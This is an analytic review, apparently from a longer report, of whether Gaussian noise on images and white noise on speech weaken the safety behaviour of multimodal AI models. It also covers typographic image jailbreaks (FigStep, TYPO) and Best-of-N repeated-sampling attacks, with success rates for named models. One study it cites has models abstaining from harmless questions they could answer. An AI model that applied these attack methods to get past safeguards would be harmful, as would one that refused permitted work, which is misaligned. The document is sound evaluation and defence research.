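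This attack success rate measures how often a model writes something offensive, such as finishing an angry sentence with a swear word. It doesn't measure compliance with dangerous requests, so a polite explanation of how to make a weapon wouldn't count. The rates below are percentages, written as clean → noisy.

| Output scored as | MiniGPT-4-13B | InternVL2-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six | 34.8 → 44.1 | 50.5 → 57.2 | 57.7 → 60.1 |
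| Toxicity | 30.5 → 38.2 | 44.3 → 51.7 | 54.4 → 56.0 |
| Profanity | 25.1 → 31.2 | 40.2 → 45.9 | 46.8 → 48.1 |
| Sexually explicit | 12.2 → 13.7 | 13.5 → 14.3 | 18.0 → 17.8 |
| Identity attack | 2.7 → 3.6 | 4.1 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 4.8 |
| Threat | 2.0 → 2.9 | 2.5 → 3.2 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Severe toxicity | 1.5 → 2.3 | 1.9 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 2.9 |

With 1,200 prompts in each condition, the standard error of the difference in the first row is about 2 points. The rise is 4.7 standard errors for MiniGPT-4 and 3.3 for InternVL2, so chance is unlikely to explain either. LLaVA's rise is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, although Wang and colleagues call it "smaller but still significant".

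By the same calculation, toxicity and profanity rose by well over two standard errors in MiniGPT-4 and InternVL2. None of the changes in the other four attributes reached two standard errors in any model, and three of the four fell slightly in LLaVA. The noise made the output of two models ruder, but there is no clear sign that it made it more threatening or hateful.

The calculation may overstate the uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues used the same prompts in both conditions and averaged three runs at a temperature of 1. They report MiniGPT-4's clean rate as 34.8% ± 1.6, where 1.6 is presumably the spread over the three runs. If LLaVA's runs varied as much, the standard error of its rise from random variation in its answers would be about 1.3 points, and the rise would still be less than twice that.

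Neither calculation accounts for the choice of picture. Wang and colleagues appear to have paired every prompt with the same picture, so a different picture, or a different noise pattern on that one, could have made the effect larger or smaller.

### More noise and newer models

The supplement to *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* adds noise levels for MiniGPT-4 and tests four newer models. The column headings give sigma on the 0-to-255 scale, and the cells give the attack success rate in per cent. In the last column, sigma is 75 for MiniGPT-4 and 70 for the others.

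| Model | Clean | 15 | 30 | 50 | 70 or 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8 | 38.5 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4 | – | 46.4 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| Ivy-VLM-3B | 29.9 | – | 35.5 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8 | – | 39.3 | 39.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9 | – | 51.5 | 52.8 | 54.0 |

A change from the clean rate has to be about 4 points to exceed two standard errors. Ivy-VLM and InternVL2.5 show changes that large at every noise level, MiniGPT-4 at 30 and above, and Qwen2.5-VL only at 70. Llama-3.2-Vision shows none. Its three small rises may not be a trend, because they are all measured against the same clean rate, and an unusually low clean result would make all three noisy rates look high.

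The models also respond differently to stronger noise. MiniGPT-4's rate levels off above noise level 30, where the remaining differences are small enough to be chance. InternVL2.5's rate rises mostly at the first level, Ivy-VLM's keeps climbing, and Qwen2.5-VL's jumps between 50 and 70. MiniGPT-4's highest rate under random noise, 46.3%, is below the 53.6% it reached with the weakest optimised image in the same study.

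Wang and colleagues report 18 toxicity rates with noise across all seven models and every noise level. All 18 are higher than the corresponding rate without noise, 11 of them by more than two standard errors. Chance alone would produce about one difference that large. So noise probably raises toxicity in this test, although the results for LLaVA and Llama are unclear.

The exact strength of the noise is uncertain. The main comparison lists MiniGPT-4's rate of 44.1% under a sigma of 0.1, or 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. A later table lists the same rate, with identical scores for all six attributes, under a sigma of 30. The two entries are almost certainly the same test, so one of the labels is wrong or loosely rounded. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusions, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which sigma to use.

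### Why noise might make outputs more toxic

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in harmful outputs mainly to training without noisy images. If a model's safety training contains only clean images, its safe behaviour may not extend to noisy ones. After they fine-tuned the three original models on safety examples with noisy images, the rise under noise shrank in MiniGPT-4 and InternVL2 and disappeared in LLaVA. However, the improvement may have come partly from the additional safety examples themselves, not just from the noise in their images.

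*CLEAR* (2026) offers indirect support. It adapts an open model, Bagel, to degraded images, raising the model's average accuracy under Gaussian noise from 59.8% to 66.3% across six benchmarks. The average gain over all types of degradation is 5.4 points, so little of the improvement is specific to Gaussian noise. The benchmarks also use ordinary questions, and a model that interprets noisy images more accurately won't necessarily write less toxic text about them.

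A second explanation is that noise shifts the model's internal representation of the picture into a region where its safety training works less well. The mathematics shows what this would require. Let $p(I)$ be the probability of a toxic continuation given picture $I$, and let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For weak noise,

$$p(I+\eta) \approx p(I) + \nabla p(I)\cdot\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top \nabla^2 p(I)\,\eta$$

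The middle term averages to zero over many noise patterns, because every pattern is as likely as its exact opposite. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(I+\eta)\big] \approx p(I) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 p(I)$$

Sensitivity to noise alone therefore doesn't explain a consistent rise in toxicity, because a sensitive model could become less toxic as often as more toxic. The probability of toxic text has to curve upwards around the clean picture, so that most changes to the picture raise it. This could happen if safety training had made toxic text unusually unlikely on clean pictures.

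If Wang and colleagues used a single noise pattern, the middle term wouldn't disappear, and that pattern could raise or lower a model's toxicity. But toxicity rose in all seven models, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if increases and decreases were equally likely and the models were independent. The models aren't fully independent, since two are versions of InternVL.

Wang and colleagues conjecture, on theoretical grounds, that noise makes harmful text more likely, but their argument supports the opposite conclusion. They define a loss that gets smaller as the output gets closer to a harmful target text, then suggest that noise increases this loss. By their definition, a larger loss means that the output is further from the harmful text. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they use the loss correctly to argue that noise weakens optimised attacks.

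The evidence that noise changes the representation is stronger than the evidence that this change causes toxicity. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that CLIP's vectors are more similar for corrupted images, which is consistent with a shift in representation but doesn't explain why the shift should lead to swearing.

### Uncertain perception and refusal

The third explanation is that noise makes the model's interpretation of the image less certain and its behaviour generally less reliable as a result. The MM-Vet results fit this loosely. MiniGPT-4 and InternVL2 lost about 10% of their clean scores under noise and had clear rises in toxicity, while LLaVA lost about 5% and had no clear rise. Three models are too few to establish a relationship.

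Uncertainty can also make a model more cautious. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) tested models on driving scenes with low light, motion blur and blocked views. Low light and motion blur led to more mentions of objects that weren't there. But severe image degradation sometimes led to fewer confident but wrong judgements about road safety, because the answers became vague. A model that hedges when given a noisy picture would not become more toxic.

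More recent work suggests that a model's refusals do not always reflect its uncertainty. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three open models harmless questions about pictures, using 2,000 picture-question pairs from each of three benchmarks. They asked each question once normally and once with an instruction to abstain unless the answer was clearly visible. The pictures were identical, but the instruction raised Qwen3-VL-8B's abstention rate from 0% to between 28% and 56%, depending on the benchmark.

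To find out whether the model was still using the picture when it abstained, Gupta and Chakraborty replaced the picture with a heavily blurred copy. They measured how much this lowered the logit $z$ of the first word of the original reply at each layer $l$:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

Blurring changed the logit both when the model answered and when it abstained. Two standard measures of uncertainty, the entropy of the next-word probabilities and the gap between the top two words, were also similar in both cases. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models could often identify the answer from the image but did not give it.

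That conclusion is stronger than the blur test supports. When a model abstains, the first word of its reply usually belongs to the refusal, so the test shows that the picture affects the refusal, not that the model knows the answer. Their second experiment is more informative. They shifted the model's internal state away from the direction associated with abstaining and counted the answers again:

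| Qwen3-VL-8B, cautious instruction | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2, unchanged | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| VQA-v2, shifted | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| POPE, unchanged | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| POPE, shifted | 68% | 1% | 33% |

On VQA-v2, a set of open-ended questions about photographs, most of the recovered answers were correct, so the model was probably capable of answering many of those questions. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the extra answers were right only about half the time, which is about what guessing would achieve.

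This work shows that a model's decision to refuse can change without a clear change in its uncertainty. Noise could act on that decision directly. But Gupta and Chakraborty used blur only as a probe, added no Gaussian noise and made no harmful requests, so their results don't show that degraded images weaken refusals.

None of this work tests a simpler possible explanation. A harmless picture may give the model something pleasant or neutral to write about, and noise may weaken that influence, giving the toxic prompt more control over the continuation. This would fit MiniGPT-4's levelling off, since the picture's influence can't fall below zero. Checking this would require the toxicity rates with no picture and with a blank one, but Wang and colleagues' results tables include neither. The blank picture matters because Zhang and colleagues found that even a plain white image can change how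 readily a model refuses.

### Noise beside a harmful request

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* comes closer to testing whether noise makes models comply with harmful requests. Its noise image contains only noise, with a sigma of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale. Other tests use an image of the harmful request in black text on white. In one version, the prompt repeats the request. In another, the prompt is a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives the refusal rates in per cent.

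| Model | No image | Blank | Noise | Request in prompt and image | Request in image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 97.1 | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
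| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 90.1 | 81.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 67.8 | 61.7 |

Compared with a blank image, noise raised refusals in seven models, lowered them in two and made no difference in one. Refusals rose by 0.6 points on average, but even the largest change was smaller than its standard error. If noise had any effect here, it slightly increased refusals.

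Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a sigma of 50, which allows a rough comparison with the toxicity experiment. The model's toxicity rose by 2.7 points and its refusals fell by 0.7. Both changes favor an attacker, but neither is large enough to rule out chance.

These results suggest that an attacker gains little by attaching random noise to a plainly harmful written request. They don't rule out an effect on borderline requests, which the study left out. Pure noise also differs from a noisy photograph because there is no underlying picture for it to obscure.

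### Harmful text drawn as an image

Drawing the request in the image had a larger effect than noise. When the request appeared in both the prompt and the image, all ten models refused less often than with the noise image, by 3.7 points on average and by more than 5 points in four of them. This is surprising because the image only repeated the written request.

When the request appeared only in the image, the models differed much more. Compared with plain text, the refusal rate fell 17.5 points for GLM-4.1V, 13.3 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 11.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-32B and Qwen3.5-9B hardly changed, and Gemma-4-31B refused more. The new wording of the prompt could explain part of the difference.

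The choice of picture can also affect refusal rates more than noise does. When the prompt contained the harmful request, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.9% of the time with an ordinary photograph and 76.9% with a harmful picture. This 14-point gap is 20 times the difference between its refusal rates with noise and blank images.

Attacks that render harmful text as an image have had mixed results in tests on commercial models. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares its own attacks with two older ones of this kind. FigStep renders the whole request as a list, while TYPO renders only the harmful phrase. The table gives the attack success rates, first for a single attempt and then for the best of five.

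| Model | FigStep | TYPO |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% / 45.9% | 5.0% / 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% / 10.1% | 11.9% / 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% / 10.1% | 4.4% / 5.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% / 3.8% | 3.8% / 5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% / 49.1% | 24.5% / 33.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% / 11.3% | 32.7% / 37.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both attacks fairly well, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable to only one. The judging was stricter than in the toxicity experiment. Three language models sorted every response into refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance, and only full compliance counted as a success. The results table has no rate for the same requests sent as ordinary text, so it doesn't show how much drawing them as images helped.

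*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) includes a text-only baseline. Against Meta's Llama 4 models, plain text rarely succeeded, while FigStep succeeded 9.1% of the time on general harmful requests and 75% on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. For GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o, the highest rates on those topics were between 17% and 24%. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and they used a single language model, GPT-4.1, as the judge. FigStep also rewrites the request and adds a harmless instruction, so the image alone may not account for the whole increase.

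Shuffling an input is another easy alternative to adding noise. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency* that models can still understand harmful text and images after shuffling, but their safety training works less well on the shuffled versions. Adding random noise to an unrelated picture, by contrast, does not change the written request.

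No public test appears to have measured how plain Gaussian noise on images affects refusals in current commercial frontier models. Azulay and colleagues tested commercial models, but not with noise. In tests by Jawaid and colleagues, the newer models lost little accuracy on noisy diagrams, but it is unknown whether the same noise would make them more likely to answer a harmful request.

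## White noise and other background sound in spoken harmful requests

Most open audio language models show no clear change when white noise is mixed into a spoken harmful request, but some become more likely to give a harmful answer and others less likely. The largest increases occur in two models with little safety training, so they may not be evidence that noise weakens refusals. Testers also send noise as a separate sound file with a written request. The noise then hides no words, but it can still change the answer, as can a silent file in some models.

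### How Jailbreak-AudioBench made noisy speech

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used Google's text-to-speech software to turn 4,700 harmful requests from four written collections into speech. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the requests into 2,497 explicit ones and 2,203 implicit ones, which are less openly harmful. Cheng and colleagues then altered each recording in 20 ways, one at a time. Seventeen edits changed the voice, for example its speed, pitch or accent. The other three added the sound of a crowd, machinery or white noise.

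Each model answered each recording once. An attack counted as successful if Llama Guard 3, Meta's model for detecting harmful text, classified the answer as harmful and the answer was longer than 50 words. Three volunteers also judged seven models' answers to 262 of the unaltered recordings, and the success rates based on their judgments were up to about 4.5 percentage points higher than Llama Guard's. Such differences are small for a model with a success rate near 50% but large for VITA-1.5, for which Llama Guard found 9 successes and the volunteers found between 14 and 19. The volunteers didn't read answers to noisy recordings, so the check doesn't show whether Llama Guard makes more mistakes when noise is present.

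The white noise was almost certainly about 30 dB quieter than the speech, although Cheng and colleagues give the signal-to-noise ratio as −30 dB for all three background sounds. That ratio literally means the noise was 30 dB louder, which would have drowned out the speech, but BLSP, one of the open models, gave harmful answers to 47.5% of the clean explicit requests and 47.3% of those with white noise. If the noise was the quieter of the two, it was a faint hiss, weaker than any of the noise in *The Talking Robot*'s tests of Whisper.

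### White noise compared with crowds and machines

The table shows each model's attack success rate on clean explicit requests and the change, in percentage points, when Cheng and colleagues added noise. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash come from the extended results they published on the project's web page.

| Model | Clean | White noise | Machine noise | Crowd noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
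| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | −0.4 | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | −4.6 | −6.1 | −7.7 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +7.0 | +20.3 | +16.1 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +22.3 | +28.6 | +27.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +0.4 | +0.2 | +4.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +1.2 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | −4.3 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | +0.4 | −2.7 | −4.2 |

The eight open models received all 2,497 requests, which gives standard errors of about 0.5 to 1.4 points for the changes in success rate. White noise raised the success rate by more than five standard errors in each of the two SALMONN models and lowered it by more than four in Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o-2.6. The changes in the other four open models were small enough to be due to chance.

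Testing eight open models with three background sounds gives 24 comparisons. Seven show a rise of more than two standard errors, seven show a fall of that size, and ten show changes too small to tell. Six of the seven rises are in the SALMONN models, and the other is in VITA-1.5 with crowd noise. A red team would therefore conclude that background noise is a strong attack if it tested only SALMONN, but might recommend it as a defence if it tested only Qwen2-Audio.

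White noise caused the smallest change of the three sounds in seven of the ten models. SpeechGPT hardly changed under white noise but lost about six points with each of the others. It converts speech into discrete units before processing it, and faint hiss may leave most of those units unchanged, but one model isn't enough to confirm this explanation. White noise is also steadier than crowd or machine noise, so the three sounds differ in more than their spectrum.

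White noise raised the success rate of implicit requests by 4.9 points on SALMONN-7B and 5.0 points on SALMONN-13B. It changed the rate by at most 1.3 points on the other six open models.

### Does noise weaken SALMONN's refusals?

The SALMONN models had little safety training to break, although their results look like the best evidence that noise can break it. They are built on Vicuna, a language model whose developers did not train it to refuse harmful requests. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) found that SALMONN-7B began its answers to spoken harmful questions with mostly the same words whether or not Llama Guard 3 judged the answer harmful. They concluded that the model tries to answer nearly everything and often avoids a harmful score only because its answer is irrelevant. SALMONN-13B followed the same pattern.

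An edit could therefore raise SALMONN's attack success rate without changing any refusals, by making the model's answers more relevant or longer. Length matters because Cheng and colleagues ignored harmful answers of 50 words or fewer. They did not report refusals, irrelevant answers and short answers separately, so their success rates can't show which of these changed.

The other edits also suggest that noise isn't unusually effective against these models. Eighteen of the 20 edits raised SALMONN-13B's rate on explicit requests. Doubling the volume of part of the recording, usually the first second, raised it by 16.1 points, and adding laughter raised it by 23.2, slightly more than white noise did. Speeding up the speech by half lowered SALMONN-13B's rate by 22.9 points but raised SALMONN-7B's by 14.3. The two models are closely related, so a simple rule such as "damaged audio weakens safety"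 can't explain both results.

In Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits lowered the rate. White noise lowered it by 4.6 points, and making part of the recording five times as loud lowered it by 4.3. The noise was probably too faint to make the requests unintelligible, so the model may have become more cautious or given poorer answers. Testing harmless requests with the same edits would help to distinguish these explanations, but Cheng and colleagues tested only harmful ones.

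As a countermeasure, they also tried preceding each recording with a spoken instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or unethical requests. This lowered attack success for every model in that test, with both clean and edited recordings, but the rates stayed high for several models. Because the instruction also worked on clean recordings, its benefit doesn't show that it makes a model less sensitive to noise.

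### What happens to the noise inside a model

Cheng and colleagues compared the internal representations of clean and edited recordings in Qwen2-Audio, MiniCPM-o-2.6 and SALMONN-7B. They took vectors from the audio encoder and several layers of the language model, then used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions, where similar vectors tend to be close together.

In all three encoders, the recordings were grouped mainly by type of edit, not by what the speaker was asking. Requests with the same edit were near one another even if their subjects were different. The models differed in what happened next:

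- In Qwen2-Audio, the recordings were grouped by meaning by layer 8. By layer 31, the edited versions lay close to the originals.
- In MiniCPM-o-2.6, the change from edit to meaning started earlier but was still incomplete at layer 27.
- In SALMONN-7B, the edits formed separate groups all the way to layer 31.

Even such faint hiss forms its own group in the encoder. Many of these encoders are based on Whisper, which uses a logarithmic spectrogram. White noise 30 dB below the speech is about 40 dB below the loudest vowels in their own frequency range, and at that level it stands out strongly in the silent parts of the spectrogram. Synthetic speech has very quiet gaps between words, so the noise changes the encoder's input considerably even though every word remains clear.

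Cheng and colleagues conclude that robust models remove the effects of the edit as they process the recording, while fragile models retain them to the end. This is plausible, and a second mapping method, UMAP, gave similar pictures. But the analysis covers only three models, and maps of this kind distort distances. Qwen2-Audio is also a poor example of a model that has removed the effect of noise. Cheng and colleagues call it robust because its success rate did not rise, but the rate fell by 4.6 to 7.7 points under the three background sounds. A small difference that is hard to see on the map might still change the answer.

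A stronger test would change the internal representation directly, as Zhang and colleagues did in their blank-image study. Adding the average effect of white noise to the representations of clean requests would show whether the difference on the map contributes to harmful answers.

### One change at a time, from quiet to loud

Hughes and colleagues varied the strength of each sound. They had a synthetic American voice read 159 direct harmful requests, then applied one change at a time to the recordings: pitch, speed, volume, echo, background noise, background music or background speech. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro and the open model DiVA on all the requests, and GPT-4o on 74 of them. No single change raised any model's attack success rate by more than about 5 percentage points.

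Even the largest gain, five points, probably overstates the effect. It amounts to eight requests out of 159. If a rate rose from 5% to 10%, the unpaired standard error would be about 2.9 points, so the difference would be less than two standard errors. The gain was also the largest among many settings and several models, and chance tends to inflate the largest of many results. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the models were resilient because their training had already covered ordinary changes to audio.

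Their background noise consisted of real recordings such as running water, sirens and gunshots. They mixed these with the requests at SNRs from −25 to 25 dB, and attack success tended to be highest above 0 dB, where the speech was louder than the noise. Music had a similar pattern. One would expect this if noise helps an attacker only when the request stays intelligible. Similarly, success fell almost to zero when the speech was more than three times its normal speed.

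Background speech rarely helped at any level. Hughes and colleagues used male and female voices in several languages, including English, German and Chinese, and suggest that the extra voices made the request too confusing. Unlike white noise, which can only cover the words of a request, a competing voice can replace them with other words.

These sweeps included no white noise, so they don't show its best or worst level. They also used synthetic speech, as Cheng and colleagues did. Neither study tested real speakers in a noisy room, who speak less regularly and usually raise their voices. Hughes and colleagues got much higher success rates with a different kind of attack, which combined several changes and tried many random versions of each request.

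### Speaking a request and adding noise to it

A tester has to know how a model responds to clean speech before attributing a harmful answer to noise. Yang and colleagues gave five models 350 harmful questions, both as text and as synthetic speech, each with a written instruction to produce detailed steps. They asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of all answers that Llama Guard 3 judged harmful.

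| Model | Written question | Spoken question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN-7B | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| SALMONN-13B | 62.6% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Asking the question in clean speech instead of text raised Qwen2-Audio's rate by about 17 points, while adding white noise lowered it by 4.6 points in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*. The two studies used different questions and scoring rules, but their opposite results show how a tester could be misled. A tester who compared written requests with noisy speech would have seen a large increase and might have attributed it to the noise, even if the noise had lowered the rate.

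The written instruction also widened the gap between speech and text. When Yang and colleagues sent Qwen2-Audio only the recording, 10.1% of its answers were harmful, compared with 6.6% when they sent only the written question. The gap was therefore 3.5 points without the instruction and 17 points with it.

Yang and colleagues report a headline success rate of 69% on spoken questions for the four open models, counting a question as successful if any of its five answers was harmful. The average share of harmful answers was 51%. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the newer Qwen2.5-Omni refused almost all spoken harmful requests in *MUSE*.

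### Noise sent beside a written request

Yang and colleagues then kept the harmful question in writing and attached a sound file without any speech. They tested the four open models with files of 2 to 14 seconds, in steps of 2 seconds, and compared the results with the written question alone. The files contained one of three signals:

- silence, in which every sample was zero
- Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as their recordings of spoken questions
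- Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1

The noise with a standard deviation of 1 is extremely loud. About a third of its values fall outside the range from −1 to 1 that audio files normally use, so ordinary software would clip them.

The effect was strongest in Qwen-Audio. With text alone, it gave a harmful answer to 19.7% of the questions in at least one of five tries. Attaching audio changed that rate by as much as 32.6 points, which must be a rise, to about 52%, because 19.7% can't fall that far. This is the most extreme result among many combinations of sound and length, but at roughly nine standard errors it is far too large for chance. The text-only baseline also had five tries per question, so extra tries don't explain the rise.

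Some of the effect in the two Qwen models seems to come from the mere presence of an audio file rather than from noise, since silence also affected both models. Similarly, a blank image changed the refusals of many vision-language models.

For the two SALMONN models, by contrast, the content of the audio file mattered. Silence changed their success rates only slightly, while random noise kept the rates high at every length. But SALMONN rarely refuses, so the noise may have changed how relevant its answers were, which is also a possible explanation for the rises under background noise in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*.

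To explain the changes, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE to map the models' internal representations of the questions. Adding noise moved the questions to a new area of the map, where the researchers argue the effects of safety training are unpredictable. As silences got longer, SALMONN's representations moved gradually in one direction, whereas noise of any length made them jump.

Part of this movement may come from how Yang and colleagues measured it. They represented each question by the average of the model's final-layer states. If that average included the audio positions, attaching a file would move it even if the model's representation of the written question stayed the same. A longer silent file would also move it further, which is the gradual shift they saw. The state just before the model starts its answer would be more informative, and they used that state elsewhere in the study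 to compare harmful and harmless questions.

They also did not report how often the models refused harmless questions with noise attached, so it's unclear whether the noise made Qwen-Audio worse at recognising harmful questions or just less likely to refuse questions in general.

### Background noise in commercial voice models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report published in August 2024, describes anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes, poor recordings and interruptions while the model was speaking made its safety behaviour less robust. The card doesn't report how often this happened or how loud the noise was.

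The measurements by Cheng and colleagues show at most a small effect. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-4o-Audio on only 262 explicit and 237 implicit requests. It gave harmful answers to two explicit requests with clean audio and to two with white noise. The largest of the 40 changes, from 20 edits on each set of requests, came from machine noise on the implicit requests, where harmful answers rose from two to six. That increase of just under 1.7 percentage points is about 1.4 standard errors.

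These results don't contradict OpenAI's warning. With so few successes, the test could easily miss a real increase of one percentage point, which would matter for a service with millions of users. Cheng and colleagues also sent single requests with faint noise, whereas OpenAI's testers may have used louder noise or longer conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, released in 2025, is the newest model in these tests of background sound. White noise added one success on the explicit requests but reduced successes on the implicit ones from 12 to 4 out of 237, a drop of about two standard errors. Crowd and machine noise lowered the success rate on both sets. Adding a single background sound gave an attacker no clear advantage. With noise, the model may have become more cautious or misunderstood some of the requests.

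## Repeating an attack with random transforms

A random transform that almost never works on a single attempt can often succeed if an attacker makes hundreds or thousands of attempts and needs only one to work. In the best-known test, four audio models from 2024 gave harmful answers to 59–87% of spoken requests after repeated attempts, although single changes to the recordings had barely affected such models. The test didn't use Gaussian noise on images or white noise on speech, so it is much better evidence that repetition is effective than that noise is.

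### The arithmetic of many attempts

If each attempt at a single request has an independent 0.2% chance of working, the repeated-sampling formula $1-(1-p)^N$ gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. A tester who tried 159 requests once each at that rate would most likely see no successes and might conclude that the model was safe.

A set of requests behaves differently, because some are much harder than others. Suppose that one request in ten has a 1.9% chance per attempt and the other nine have a 0.01% chance. The average is still about 0.2%, but success rises much more slowly:

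| Attempts per request | All requests equally hard | One in ten easy, the rest hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% | 9% |
| 500 | 63% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 99.99% | 45% |

Nearly all the easy requests succeed within a few hundred attempts, leaving the attacker with the hard ones. A tester therefore can't predict the success rate after 500 attempts from the single-attempt rate without also knowing how difficulty varies between requests.

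### What Best-of-N changed

Hughes and colleagues published their method, Best-of-N jailbreaking, in December 2024. For each of 159 harmful requests, a program applied a random combination of changes, sent the result to the model and had GPT-4o judge the answer. It repeated this with a new combination each time until an attempt succeeded or it reached the limit of 7,200 attempts for images and audio or 10,000 for text. The success rates below exclude the judge's false positives, which the researchers removed by hand.

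Each image showed the request as written text. The program varied the image's dimensions, the coloured blocks in the background, and the text's font, size, thickness, colour and position.

For audio, people read the requests aloud, and the program combined changes to speed, pitch, volume, and the levels of background speech, noise and music. The background sounds came from the same three recordings every time, so the noise varied only in loudness between attempts.

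| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Audio, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 67% | – |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| DiVA | – | – | 87% |

For comparison, a single unaltered text request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

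On GPT-4o, 49% of the text requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 89% within 10,000, so making a hundred times as many attempts did not quite double the success rate.

### The power law and its forecasts

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after $N$ attempts roughly followed a power law for most models:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the type of input. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve the left side, so the new success rate would be the square root of the old one. A rate of 30% would rise to 55%, then to 74% after another tenfold increase in attempts.

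This slow rise seems to conflict with the formula for a single request, where the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the conflict using the Best-of-N data. They found that each request did follow the exponential formula, and that the power law appeared only in the average, because of a long tail of very hard requests. If the share of requests with single-attempt chance $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ when $p$ is small, the average failure rate after many attempts is

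$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\, C p^{b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\,p^{b-1}\,dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$$

where $C$ and $\Gamma(b)$ are constants. When success is close to 100%, the failure rate and the negative logarithm of the success rate are almost equal, which gives the power law. The explanation also accounts for an exception. Success on Meta's Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and every request to that model succeeded within the limit, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average down.

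A tester can use the curve to estimate risk without running every attempt. From the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points (2.5 for audio, 4.4 for text and 6.3 for images). The forecasts were usually too low for the models with the highest final rates, partly because the calculation assumed that requests that had not yet succeeded never would. Giving those requests a small chance of success improved some text forecasts, but it overestimated success with images by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The forecast therefore depends heavily on what the tester assumes about these requests.

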